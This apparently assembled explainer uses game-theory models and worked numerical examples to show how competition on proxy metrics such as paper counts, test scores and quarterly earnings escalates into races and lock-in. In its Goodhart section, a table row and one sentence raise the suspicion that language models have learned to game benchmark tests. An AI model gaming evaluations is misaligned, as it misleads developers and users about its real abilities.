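# How competition on a proxy metric becomes a race and locks in

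## Goals, metrics and competitors: the basic setting

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they care about but cannot easily measure. Exam results stand in for learning, publication counts for good research, and quarterly profits for the health of a company. When several people or organisations compete on such a number, and each one's reward depends on beating the others, they may put more and more effort into the number and less into the thing it stands for. Even those who dislike the contest then stand to lose by leaving it. Economists, education researchers, biologists and computer scientists have each described parts of this process, mostly using their own terms.

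A university department has one post to fill and a hundred applicants. Its *goal* is to hire someone who will do reliable research. The hiring committee cannot read everything the applicants have written, so it sorts them by how many papers each has published. The paper count is the *metric*, the applicants are the *competitors*, and whoever computes and publishes the counts (here the committee, elsewhere a newspaper or a citation database) is the *ranking body*. An applicant with twelve papers wins the post if everyone else has ten, but loses it if someone has fifteen. The post is a *relative reward* because it depends on an applicant's position among rivals, not on the applicant's total alone.

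Counting papers makes some sense, because someone who has found out a great deal will usually have published a fair amount. But an applicant can also raise the count by splitting one solid study into two papers, which adds no knowledge. Work of that sort is *metric-only effort*. The *distortion* is the gap between what competitors do for the metric and what would best serve the goal.

### Why anyone uses a stand-in

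John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) give the most general account of the problem in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They describe a *regulator* that has a goal and rewards or selects *agents* according to a proxy. The department is a regulator in this sense, and the applicants are its agents. The description also fits the brain's dopamine system and the plumage of peacocks, so a proxy can diverge from its goal without anyone cheating or even intending anything. They call this divergence, which is often only partial, *proxy failure*.

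A department cannot easily drop the proxy and pursue the goal directly, partly because it still has to choose between candidates. If the committee prefers Ana to Ben, Ben to Chloe, and Chloe to Ana, it cannot settle on anyone. John and colleagues point out that a committee that can consistently pick the better of any two candidates has in effect put them all on one scale, even if it weighed a dozen separate considerations in each judgement and never wrote down a number.

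The committee then has to base the scale on something it can observe by the deadline. Reading every paper takes months. The committee could learn a good deal about reliability by repeating each applicant's main experiment, but that would cost far more than the post. It may take ten years to find out whether the work holds up. On this account, a perfect proxy would require a model that could foresee the consequences of anything an agent might do, which no regulator has.

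An imperfect proxy does not have to fail, but John and colleagues expect pressure towards failure when the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are many ways to raise it that are at least partly independent of the goal. Their opening case is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid a bounty for each rat's tail. Killing rats raised the count of tails and served the goal. But people soon noticed live rats without tails, and some residents began breeding rats for the bounty. When the programme ended, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

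Raising the proxy alone often seems to take less effort than raising the proxy and the goal together, so agents looking for the easiest way to raise the proxy tend to find ways that don't advance the goal. John and colleagues also suggest that more complicated systems are likelier to contain such shortcuts, though they acknowledge that this hasn't been rigorously tested. They list several things that limit the pressure on the proxy. Some proxies are hard to fake because the goal produces them. Some regulators are under pressure themselves, like a firm that will lose out in the market if its bonus scheme rewards the wrong work. Where a regulator faces few such constraints, as in some public institutions, they expect the failure to last.

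### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks started to set targets for the quantity of money in the economy, hoping to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst in the measures that the banks had picked. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited observation and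 no deeper analysis. Quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he says he is better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate government programmes, reached a conclusion similar to Goodhart's at about the same time. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say he arguably got there first. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart had described how a number stops predicting, and Campbell added that the activity being monitored suffers too. In one of his examples, a schools experiment in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement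 test, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the test.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the best-known wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law*, the sentence concerned examination performance. Once everyone expects to get an upper-second degree, the grade is less useful for telling students apart.

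Critics allege distortions of this kind in many fields, five of which appear below. The entries for science, schooling and company earnings draw on John and colleagues, who gathered such claims from the literature but did not measure the distortions. Distortion of AI benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models, is so far only suspected. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) raises the possibility that language models, which learn from internet text, have picked up ways to game particular tests.

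| Field | Goal | Metric | Alleged distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Reliable research | Publication counts | More papers, with less care in each |
| University rankings | Good teaching and research | Place in a league table | Money and staff time go to whatever the table counts |
| Schooling | Knowledge and skills | Standardised test scores | Teaching to the test |
| Company earnings | Value of the firm | Quarterly returns | Staff raise the figure at the firm's expense |
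| AI benchmarks | Models that are useful in practice | Score on a shared test | Models do well on the test and less well elsewhere |

### One optimiser or many competitors

Neither law identifies who adapts or explains why people carry on once they can all see the damage. In Goodhart's later account, people who face a target have a reason to change their behaviour to meet it, and the authority that set the target has a reason to overlook the manipulation because it would like to announce a success. This account doesn't explain why nobody stops, which depends a good deal on whether one party is pursuing the metric or many are.

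Suppose there is only one. A drug company screens ten thousand compounds with a cheap laboratory test and keeps the top scorer. Manheim and Garrabrant write the score as

M = G + error,

where M is the metric and G the true value. A compound with a very high M probably has a high G, but it has probably had a lucky error as well, so its true value will on average fall short of its score. If G and the error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, about half of the winner's lead over the average compound is luck. Selecting by M still helps in that case. It can do harm when very large errors are more common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives the condition: if the error follows a power law (a distribution in which extreme values are far less rare than on a bell curve) with a thicker tail than the goal has, then among the top scorers a higher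 M goes with a lower G.

The company in this example has no rival. If it notices the problem, it can buy a better test or stop. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of failure, and only the kind they call adversarial requires a second party with its own aims. Even then, the second party can be one person gaming a rule.

An applicant for the university post is in a worse position, because if she stops splitting papers while the others continue, she drops down the list, even if she knows the practice is pointless. John and colleagues argue that judging performance on a relative scale naturally leads to inflation, in which everyone produces more of the proxy and the level needed to win rises to match. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) models the same structure with two AI laboratories competing on one benchmark, where the top system takes a disproportionate share of attention,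 traffic and later contracts. A contest is a *race* if each competitor's effort on the metric gives its rivals reason to increase theirs.

Machine-learning research on Goodhart's law has mostly dealt with a single model trained against a flawed reward. *CHASE* (2026) distinguishes that work from its own subject, a population of documents that repeatedly adapt to a search ranking. Each document adapts to an environment that includes the others.

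### Hockey helmets

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and two of its terms describe the applicant's predicament. A competitor's *best response* is the choice that gives it the best result, given what the others do. A set of choices is a *Nash equilibrium* when everyone is playing a best response. No one can then gain by changing their choice alone, but the equilibrium need not be good for the people in it.

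The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, used ice hockey as his everyday example. In 1969 Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick, and *Newsweek* examined why professionals played without helmets. One player said that going without was foolish but that he did it "because the other guys don't" wear them. He added that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. Another player, Don Awrey, said he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that Boston television viewers knew he did not wear one. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players who skate without helmets almost always vote for a helmet rule when the ballot is secret.

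Many players went without helmets because they believed a helmet would make them less effective on the ice. Others feared ridicule. In game theory, these reasons lead to different games. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| Why players go bareheaded | One player's choice | Payoff if the others wear helmets | Payoff if the others are bareheaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A helmet costs a competitive edge | Helmet | 2 | 0 |
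| A helmet costs a competitive edge | Bareheaded | 3 | 1 |
| A lone helmet invites ridicule | Helmet | 2 | 0 |
| A lone helmet invites ridicule | Bareheaded | 1 | 1 |

If wearing a helmet puts a player at a disadvantage, each player does better bareheaded whatever the others do. Going bareheaded gives 3 rather than 2 when the others wear helmets, and 1 rather than 0 when they don't. In this *prisoner's dilemma*, everybody goes bareheaded and gets 1, although everybody would get 2 if they all wore helmets. If the only drawback of a helmet is ridicule, the payoff for being bareheaded among helmeted players falls below 2, and the other payoffs stay the same. The result is a *coordination game*, in which each player does best to copy the others. It has two equilibria, one with helmets and one without, and the players can get stuck in the one without, which is worse for everybody.

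Schelling sees a large practical difference between coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas. In a coordination game, it can be enough for everyone to become confident that the others will switch, since nobody then wants to switch back. A prisoner's dilemma needs an enforceable rule, because each player would return to the old choice as soon as he could. Either game can produce *lock-in*, in which a state persists even though most participants think it is poor, because none of them would gain by being the only one to leave it.

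Splitting papers looks more like the lost edge than the ridicule, since it helps an applicant whether or not the others do it. Schelling also asked how many players would have to hold back together to come out ahead even if everyone else carried on as before. In a contest for a fixed number of places, that group may have to include nearly everyone competing, because the places its members give up go to people outside it.

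*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who publishes a scoring formula, as a lender might for credit, and people who can inflate their data at a cost. If the formula gives an item the weight β, and inflating that item by an amount a costs ca²/2, the best response is to inflate it by β/c. If β = 2 and c = 1, each person inflates the item by 2, which adds 4 to their score and costs them 2. The statistician anticipates this and subtracts 4 from everyone's score. Everyone ends up with the score that honest data would have earned them, but is 2 worse off because of the cost of inflating. A person who stopped inflating while others continued would save that 2 but lose 4 from their score.

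Hennessy and Goodhart call this an "inefficient equilibrium", and it explains why nobody stops. Each competitor's best amount of inflation is 2 whatever the others do, so the waste settles at one level and there is not yet a race. The waste would climb only if one competitor's effort increased what the next competitor gained by adding more effort.

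## Why each competitor gains by serving the metric

In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, the only thing people could do about their score was inflate it. Most competitors also have to choose how to divide their limited time among several kinds of work. Economists usually analyse that choice with the *multitask model*, which begins with one worker, one employer and no rivals.

### Two tasks and one test

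*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) takes its leading example from an American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the money to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives the worker two tasks. Most economic models of the time had only one, so a stronger incentive simply meant more work, which is much how the supporters reasoned.

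Suppose a teacher divides her week between basic skills, which a test measures, and reasoning, which nobody can measure. She likes teaching and will happily do forty hours of it for a fixed salary. She doesn't mind how she splits the hours, so if the school asks for twenty of each, she does that. The school then adds a small bonus for every point on the test. Each hour she moves from reasoning to basic skills now earns her a little more, so she moves them all. Even a tiny bonus has this effect, and a bigger one only gets her to work longer hours, all on basic skills.

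If the school thinks basic skills are worthless without reasoning, the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the equivalent result for a building contractor whose client can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail. The client should pay a fixed price, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk and the client can measure punctuality precisely.

The teacher abandons reasoning completely because an hour is just an hour to her, whatever she does with it. A more typical teacher would mind more and more as she neglected it. For her, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus α, which in simplified notation is

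α = (B₁ − sB₂) / (1 + rσ²m).

B₁ is what an extra hour on basic skills is worth to the school, and B₂ is the same for reasoning. The letter s stands for the hours on reasoning the teacher drops for each hour she adds to basic skills. In the denominator, σ² measures how much luck there is in the test scores, r is how much she dislikes risk, and m is how quickly extra hours on basic skills become a burden.

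Suppose the test is perfectly accurate, so the scores contain no luck and the denominator is 1. Say an hour of either subject is worth 10 and the teacher drops half an hour of reasoning for each hour she adds to basic skills. The best bonus is then 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5, half of what the extra hour seems to be worth. If an hour of reasoning is worth 20, the best bonus is zero. If it is worth 25, the best bonus is −2.5, which means the school should fine her for good results. She could avoid the fine by getting bad results on purpose, so in practice the school does best to pay no bonus. If teaching basic skills made reasoning easier to teach, s would be negative and the best bonus would be more than 10.

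The school could also give the two subjects to different teachers and pay a bonus only for basic skills.

Some business practices fit the model. McDonald's, Burger King and similar chains owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the others. A franchisee paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees own the business, so they lose money if they let it run down. A manager paid the same way could chase this month's sales at the expense of the restaurant's future. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer such cases as consistent with their theory but acknowledge that some have other explanations. For example, home-building contracts may lack penalties for lateness because householders keep changing the design.

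### Luck and distortion

A measure can be poor in two ways, which Baker (2002) calls *risk* and *distortion* in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*. Risk is how much luck affects the measure, and distortion is how far the actions that raise it differ from the actions that serve the goal. If a company pays a junior salesman according to its total profit, the measure has little distortion but a lot of risk, since he has hardly any influence on the total. The number of phone calls he makes depends little on luck, but it is a highly distorted measure.

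Distortion in a metric is by itself a reason to tie pay to it less strongly. Suppose an hour of careful research adds 5 to the goal and 3 to a researcher's metric, while an hour of splitting papers adds nothing to the goal and 4 to the metric. She needs e²/2 in pay to make up for spending e hours on either activity, and her employer pays b for each point on the metric. She does best with 3b hours of research and 4b hours of splitting. Her total pay has to make up for all of her effort, including what she puts into splitting.

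| Pay per point (b) | Hours of research | Hours of splitting | Value to the goal | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 15 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The net gain is highest when b is 0.6. Beyond that, higher pay still produces more research, but the extra splitting costs more than the extra research is worth. Above 1.2, the employer would do better to pay nothing for the metric. If research added 5 to the metric and splitting added nothing, the best rate would be 1 and the net gain would be 12.5.

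Baker measures distortion by the angle between two arrows. One shows how much each activity adds to the goal, here (5, 0), and the other shows how much each adds to the metric, here (3, 4). The cosine of the angle is 0.6, which is also the best rate of pay in this example because the arrows have the same length. Paying at that rate achieves 36% of the possible gain, which is the cosine squared.

The theory predicts that if workers dislike risk, employers should use less incentive pay where results depend more on chance. According to *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), empirical research has given little support to this prediction. The case for weak incentives on a distorted measure doesn't depend on it, since the table above involves no luck.

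### Adding a rival

An employer who notices the splitting can lower b, but applicants for a university post can't make a similar change. The post is worth just as much to them when the paper count is a poor measure of good research, and each applicant also has to consider what the others will do.

In a simple example, two researchers compete for a prize worth 10. Each can work honestly or game the metric, and gaming always gives the higher score. If they tie, they share the prize. Honest work is worth 3 to whoever does it, win or lose, perhaps because it is more interesting. The table gives one researcher's payoffs.

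| Her choice | Rival is honest | Rival games |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 3 |
| Game | 10 | 5 |

Each competitor does better by gaming the metric, whatever the other does. So both game it and get 5 each, when they would have gotten 8 each if neither had. The hockey players who feared losing their edge faced the same prisoner's dilemma.

If honest work is worth h, a competitor facing an honest rival gets 5 + h by working honestly and 10 by gaming the metric. Against a rival who games it, the competitor gets h by working honestly and 5 by gaming. Gaming is the better choice in both cases as long as h is less than 5, which is half the prize. With a prize of 20, honest work would have to be worth more than 10 to change the result. With a prize of 4, the original value of 3 would be enough. A metric that works well enough when the prize is small can therefore fail when the prize is large, even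 if the metric hasn't changed.

The table leaves out what the research is worth to everyone else. Honest work might lead to a cure for a disease, but if the researcher gets only 3 from it, she still does better by gaming the metric.

### Ten competitors

Now suppose ten researchers compete, with a prize of 10 for each of the top five. Ties for the last places are broken at random. If everyone is honest, each can expect 5 from the prizes and 3 from the work, or 8 in all. If everyone games, each can expect 5. One gamer among nine honest researchers gets 10, and one honest researcher among nine gamers gets 3. Whatever the other nine do, each researcher can expect more from gaming, so all ten do it and the dilemma is the same as before.

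The advantage of gaming depends on how many others game. It is 2 when nobody else does, rises to about 5.3 when four or five others do, and falls back to 2 when all nine do. It rises at first because the early gamers take places that honest researchers might have won, which makes staying honest a worse option. It falls once gamers outnumber the places and have to compete with each other.

Suppose honest work is worth somewhat more, say 6, which would keep both researchers honest in the two-person game. Ten honest researchers would then get 11 each, and none of them would gain by gaming. But there is another equilibrium, in which eight game and two don't. A gamer can expect 6.25 and would get 6 by turning honest, while an honest researcher gets 6 and could expect only 5.56 by gaming. With the same prizes and metric, the group therefore stays in whichever of these two states it starts in.

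Suppose honest work is again worth 3 and there is a single prize of 10. If all ten competitors are honest, each can expect 1 from the prize and 3 from the work. A lone gamer would take the whole prize, so someone games the metric. A second gamer can expect 5 and a third 3.33, both more than the 3 from honest work. A fourth could expect only 2.50 and is better off working honestly. Three competitors therefore game the metric and seven don't, but the model doesn't determine which three.

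| Prizes for ten competitors | Payoff if all are honest | Equilibrium | Payoff in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five prizes of 10 | 8 | All ten game | 5 |
| One prize of 10 | 4 | Three game, seven are honest | 3.33 for gamers, 3 for the honest |
| One prize of 50 | 8 | All ten game | 5 |

The single prize of 10 reduces gaming because it cuts the total prize money to a fifth, not because there is only one prize. If the whole 50 goes into one prize, all ten competitors game the metric again, because even a tenth of 50 is more than 3. How many people game the metric depends on how much each can still expect to win once others are gaming it too. A reformer who looked only at the metric would miss this, because it is equally easy to game in all three contests.

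Even with the single prize of 10, the winner is always a gamer. Someone who saw only the prizewinners would think nobody in the field worked honestly, when seven out of ten do.

Each of these researchers chooses only whether to game the metric. The next section covers contests in which they also choose how much effort to put in.

### Investors who expect the inflation

In these games, whoever awards the prize takes the scores at face value. But in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, the statistician allowed for the inflation and people still inflated. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that the same can happen with company earnings. In his model, managers inflate earnings even though the stock market is never fooled. Many academic economists in the 1980s had thought that because the market can't be systematically fooled, managers who care about the share price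 have no reason to inflate this year's profits at the company's expense.

In the model, a company's *natural* earnings have a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a temporary part, which is luck. Investors see only reported earnings. When these rise, investors raise their forecast of future earnings a little, because part of the rise may last. The manager can add to this year's earnings by taking from next year's. For example, she might spend less on looking after clients or raise prices she had kept low to win customers. Outsiders can't tell these measures apart from ordinary changes in costs and demand.

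If investors discount the future at 10% a year, the first dollar of this hidden borrowing does no harm, because it costs $1.10 next year. Each further dollar costs more than that, because the manager has to give up better and better investments to get it.

She sells a fraction π of her shares at this year's price and keeps the rest. She borrows until the cost of the last dollar is

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πw/r),

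where r is the discount rate and w is the weight investors give to current earnings in their forecasts. If she sells no shares, π is 0, the last dollar costs 1 + r, and she doesn't borrow at a loss. If r, π and w are all 0.1, she goes on until the last dollar costs $1.34. In effect she turns down hidden investments that would return 30%, although anything above 10% would be good for the company.

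The same investors would underestimate an honest manager's earnings. Suppose her company's natural earnings are 100, and companies like hers borrow 10 from the next year's earnings every year, which lowers those earnings by 12. She reports 98, which is 100 plus the new 10 minus the 12 lost to last year's borrowing. Investors know about the borrowing, so they add 2 and correctly conclude that natural earnings are 100. If she stops borrowing this year, she still loses 12 to last year's borrowing and reports 88. Investors don't know that she has stopped, so they add the usual 2 and conclude that natural earnings have fallen to 90.

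Suppose a company's sole owner is about to sell a tenth of her shares, and she stops raising this year's earnings at next year's expense. Investors lower their forecast by 1 a year, which takes 10 off the value of the company. She loses 10 in this year's earnings and another 1 on the shares she sells. Next year, the company saves about 12, worth about 11 today, and its earnings look better than investors expected because she has nothing to make up for. But by then she owns only nine-tenths of the company, so her part of the saving is worth about 10. Being honest leaves her about 1 worse off because she sold some of her shares this year.

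Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma between the manager and the market. Both would prefer that the manager report honest earnings and that investors believe them. But if investors believed the earnings, inflating them would work, so the manager would start doing it. This happens in the model even without a rival company, because investors judge the manager by what they expect managers in her position to do.

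The problem gets worse as π rises. Besides a planned sale, Stein lists other reasons a manager could care about today's price, including the threat of a takeover, the need to issue new shares, and pay tied to the share price. The problem also gets worse as w rises, so managers have the most reason to distort earnings where earnings are most informative. A new biotechnology firm with no product yet is under less pressure, because investors can learn little about its future from its current losses. A money manager told Stein that analysts joke that they don't worry about such firms' current earnings until those earnings turn positive.

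The economist Michael Jensen, who thought market pressure disciplined managers, pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment, which suggests that a manager who cared about the price wouldn't cut it. Stein replied that managers under pressure accept only very profitable projects, so investors are right to welcome any project they announce. Managers also have little reason to cut spending on a new factory, because everyone can see it. In Stein's model, managers cut spending that outsiders can't easily distinguish from running costs, which makes the damage hard to find in company accounts.

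### Asking the executives

Researchers can get around that difficulty by asking the people who make the cuts. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed financial executives in late 2003. They e-mailed a questionnaire to 3,174 members of a professional organisation, contacted some others through business-school forums, and distributed paper copies at a conference in New York. About one in ten of those approached replied, providing answers from 401 firms. The researchers also interviewed 20 senior executives, promising them anonymity. They told everyone that the questions were about legal practices, not fraud.

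Of the executives surveyed, 78% said they would give up some economic value, mostly a small or moderate amount, to report smoother earnings. When asked what their company might do if it looked likely to miss an earnings target, 79.9% agreed that it would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% that it would delay a new project even at a small loss of value. Only 7.9% said it would change its accounting assumptions.

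Another question described a project that would return 16% to a company whose capital cost 12%, but would lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share. When the company would have earned $2.00 without the project, and so could still reach $1.90 with it, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average. When the project would lower earnings from $1.90 to $1.80, the average fell to 59%, even though the project was equally profitable in both cases.

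The finance chiefs' reasons for avoiding a miss are close to Stein's model. One of the most common, which 60% gave, was that outsiders might suspect the firm of hidden problems. In interviews, several said "you have to start with the premise that every company manages earnings". If every well-run company can find an extra cent or two when it needs to, investors will assume that a company that falls a cent short has already tried everything, which is the same problem the manager who reported 88 had.

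Executives also feared for their careers. More than three-quarters agreed that meeting targets helped the management team's reputation, compared with 40% who said it helped employees earn bonuses. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one said. *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, a press release about the survey from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, quotes Rajgopal as saying that finance chiefs dislike the system but are "forced to play the game or risk losing their jobs". Most executives still thought they were making the right choice, because they expected a missed target to do more harm than the sacrifice. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees said every company would or should take such steps, provided they were legal and not too costly.

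Graham and colleagues acknowledge that surveys record beliefs, which may differ from what people do, and that executives may repeat explanations they learned in business school. The firms surveyed were larger and had better credit ratings than American listed companies in general, so the results are weaker evidence about start-ups and firms in distress. The survey also came soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when an executive might have found it easier to admit to cutting maintenance than to adjusting the books.

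The researchers suggest that their figures may be a lower bound, because people don't like to admit to destroying value, but executives who resent the market's demands also have a reason to exaggerate the harm. Harvey suggested in the press release that the executives may have been so frank to draw attention to the problem. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006) went on to claim that companies chasing earnings targets destroy more value than recent high-profile frauds had. Answers about what a company might do are weak support for such a large claim.

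### What companies did

Later evidence from company records supports the executives on several points. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) compares firms whose profits just met Wall Street forecasts with firms that just missed. The firms that just met them increased research and development spending more slowly and afterwards produced less innovation. This makes sense if some firms reached the target by cutting research. If meeting a forecast only reflected good management or good luck, one would expect the opposite pattern.

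The executives also seem to have good reason to fear missing a target. In a column for VoxEU on an earlier version of the work, Terry reported that managers who just missed had total pay around 7% lower and their firms' stock returns were around two-thirds of a percent lower. According to the published paper, chief executives who just missed also left their firms more often. Tangible investment, such as buildings and machinery, showed no similar break, which fits Stein's view that managers avoid cutting what investors can easily see. Research is a less perfect example of hidden spending, because American companies report it separately. But investors who see a cut may not know whether the company ran out of good ideas or wanted to reach its target.

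Managers partly choose which side of the forecast they end up on, so these comparisons are not experiments. A firm that misses by a cent may have refused to cut research or may have had nothing left to cut. The records are good evidence that some firms adjust research to meet targets, but they aren't enough to estimate how much research is lost across the economy. Terry estimates that loss with a model of economic growth, in which pressure to meet targets slows growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers social welfare by about 1%.

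The same model's results differ from the survey's on who bears the loss. The executives described giving up their own companies' value. Terry finds that the pressure raises firm value by about 1% overall, because it also restrains managers whose interests conflict with those of shareholders, much as Jensen argued. Society loses because research also benefits other firms and consumers, and the company doing it can't collect those benefits. Both accounts can be right, since a company may lose by postponing a good project this quarter and still gain from having a manager who knows that investors are watching. If so, having companies report earnings less often, as some reformers propose, would protect some research but also weaken the restraint on managers.

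## How rivalry raises effort on the metric

Two applicants for a university post have ten papers each. One splits a study into two papers and now has eleven. The other's work is no worse than before, but she is now second and needs an eleventh paper to regain an even chance. If she writes two more, her rival falls behind and faces the same choice.

Unlike in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, each competitor's best amount of effort here depends on what her rivals do.

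### The Tullock contest

The simplest model of this is the *Tullock contest*, in which each competitor's chance of winning equals her share of the total effort. A competitor who puts in 30 hours against her rivals' combined 70 has a 30% chance. She can't recover that effort if she loses. The economist Gordon Tullock began this line of work in 1967, according to *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018). He was interested in rent-seeking, which means spending resources to win a privilege, such as a monopoly, without producing anything.

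Let V be the value of the prize, x a competitor's effort (measured by what it costs her) and Y the total effort of her rivals. She can expect to gain

Vx/(x + Y) − x.

Another unit of effort adds VY/(x + Y)² to her expected winnings and costs her 1. She should carry on until the two are equal, so her best response is

x = √(VY) − Y.

Suppose a contestant is competing for a prize worth 100 and her only rival spends 1. Her best response is to spend 9. If she stayed at 1 while the rival went up to 9, her chance of winning would drop from 50% to 10%. The rival's best response to 9 is 21, hers to 21 is about 24.8, and the two soon settle at 25 each. The race stops there because neither gains by changing her effort alone. Each still has an even chance of winning, as when both spent 1, but now expects a gain of 25 instead of 49.

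With n identical competitors, Y is (n − 1)x. Putting this into the condition for the best response gives

x = (n − 1)V/n²,

and together they spend (n − 1)V/n. For a prize of 100:

| Competitors | Each spends | All spend | Each one's chance | Each one's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 20% | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 10% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 1% | 0.01 |

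As the number of competitors grows, each spends less because her chance of winning is smaller, but their total spending rises. Ten competitors together spend nine-tenths of the prize's value.

Economists have been puzzled to see a few rivals spend heavily, because spending should get close to the full value of the prize only when the field is large. *Optimal Sequential Contests* offers the explanation that a few competitors are enough to use up almost the whole prize if they move one after another and can see what earlier ones have done. Published scores and rankings give latecomers that kind of information.

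In this model, the share of the prize that competitors spend doesn't depend on its size, so ten competitors would together spend 900 on a prize of 1,000. This assumes that each unit of effort costs the same. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyses a contest in which costs rise with the square of effort. In that contest, competitors spend a larger share of a bigger prize.

People in contest experiments spend more than the equilibrium predicts. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed the laboratory studies and found median overspending of 72%. At that rate, two people competing for 100 would spend 43 each instead of 25, and ten people would spend about 155 in total, more than the prize is worth. Sheremeta's possible explanations include mistakes, misjudged probabilities and the pleasure of winning. People in real contests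 may therefore also spend more than the equilibrium predicts, at least when they are new to the contest.

### When the spending is waste

Some of what applicants do to win a research post is useful research, whereas effort in rent-seeking produces nothing and is all wasted. Suppose that for each unit of effort, the competitor loses 1 and everyone else gains s in total. The total value of the contest is then the prize of 100, minus the total effort, plus s times the total effort.

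| Value to others of a unit of effort (s) | Worth of the contest with two competitors | Worth of the contest with ten competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 125 | 145 |

When s is above 1, more rivalry benefits the group as a whole, although it leaves each competitor worse off. When s is below 1, every extra competitor adds to the loss. Competitors behave the same way in all four rows because s doesn't affect their own chances.

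Extra effort probably also becomes less valuable as the race goes on. The first few checks on a result may catch serious errors, while the thirtieth catches almost nothing. An author will still add the thirtieth if it improves her chances. Competition that at first serves the goal can therefore end up wasting effort, even if nobody starts to cheat.

Effort that produces nothing may still be useful if it shows who is more able. In the Tullock contest above, the competitors are identical and the winner is lucky, so the result reveals nothing about ability. When people differ, the more able may be willing to put more effort into a signal, which helps employers identify them. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) considers firms that invest in ways suited to the workers they hire. If no one signals, workers avoid the effort, but the firms invest less well because they can't tell workers apart.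 Making the test harder doesn't necessarily reduce the total effort, because people do less signalling but each step takes more effort.

### Contests that employers design

Some employers set up contests deliberately. Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, observed that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not tripled that day. They suggested that the president's salary is a prize that makes people work harder while they hope to win it.

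In their model, two workers compete, and each one's output is her effort plus some luck. (Lazear and Rosen mainly have in mind effort spent on acquiring skills.) Whoever produces more gets the prize W₁ and the other gets W₂, however narrow the margin. Each worker adds effort until

(W₁ − W₂) × g = the cost of one more unit of effort,

where g is how much one more unit raises her chance of winning when the two are level. Only the gap between the prizes affects how hard she works. Adding 20 to both prizes would attract more applicants but wouldn't get any more effort out of them.

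For example, let g be 0.1 and let e units of effort cost e²/2, so that the next unit costs about e. With a gap of 60, each worker puts in 6 units of effort. If a unit of output is worth 6 to the firm, that is the right amount, since any further unit would cost the worker more than it was worth. Firms competing for workers have to pay out what the workers produce, which is worth 36 each on average, so the prizes are 66 and 6. After subtracting the cost of her effort, each worker can expect 18. A firm that raised the gap to 90 would get 9 units from each worker and could pay 54 on average, but the effort would cost each of them 40.5 and leave only 13.5, so workers would go to a firm that kept the gap at 60.

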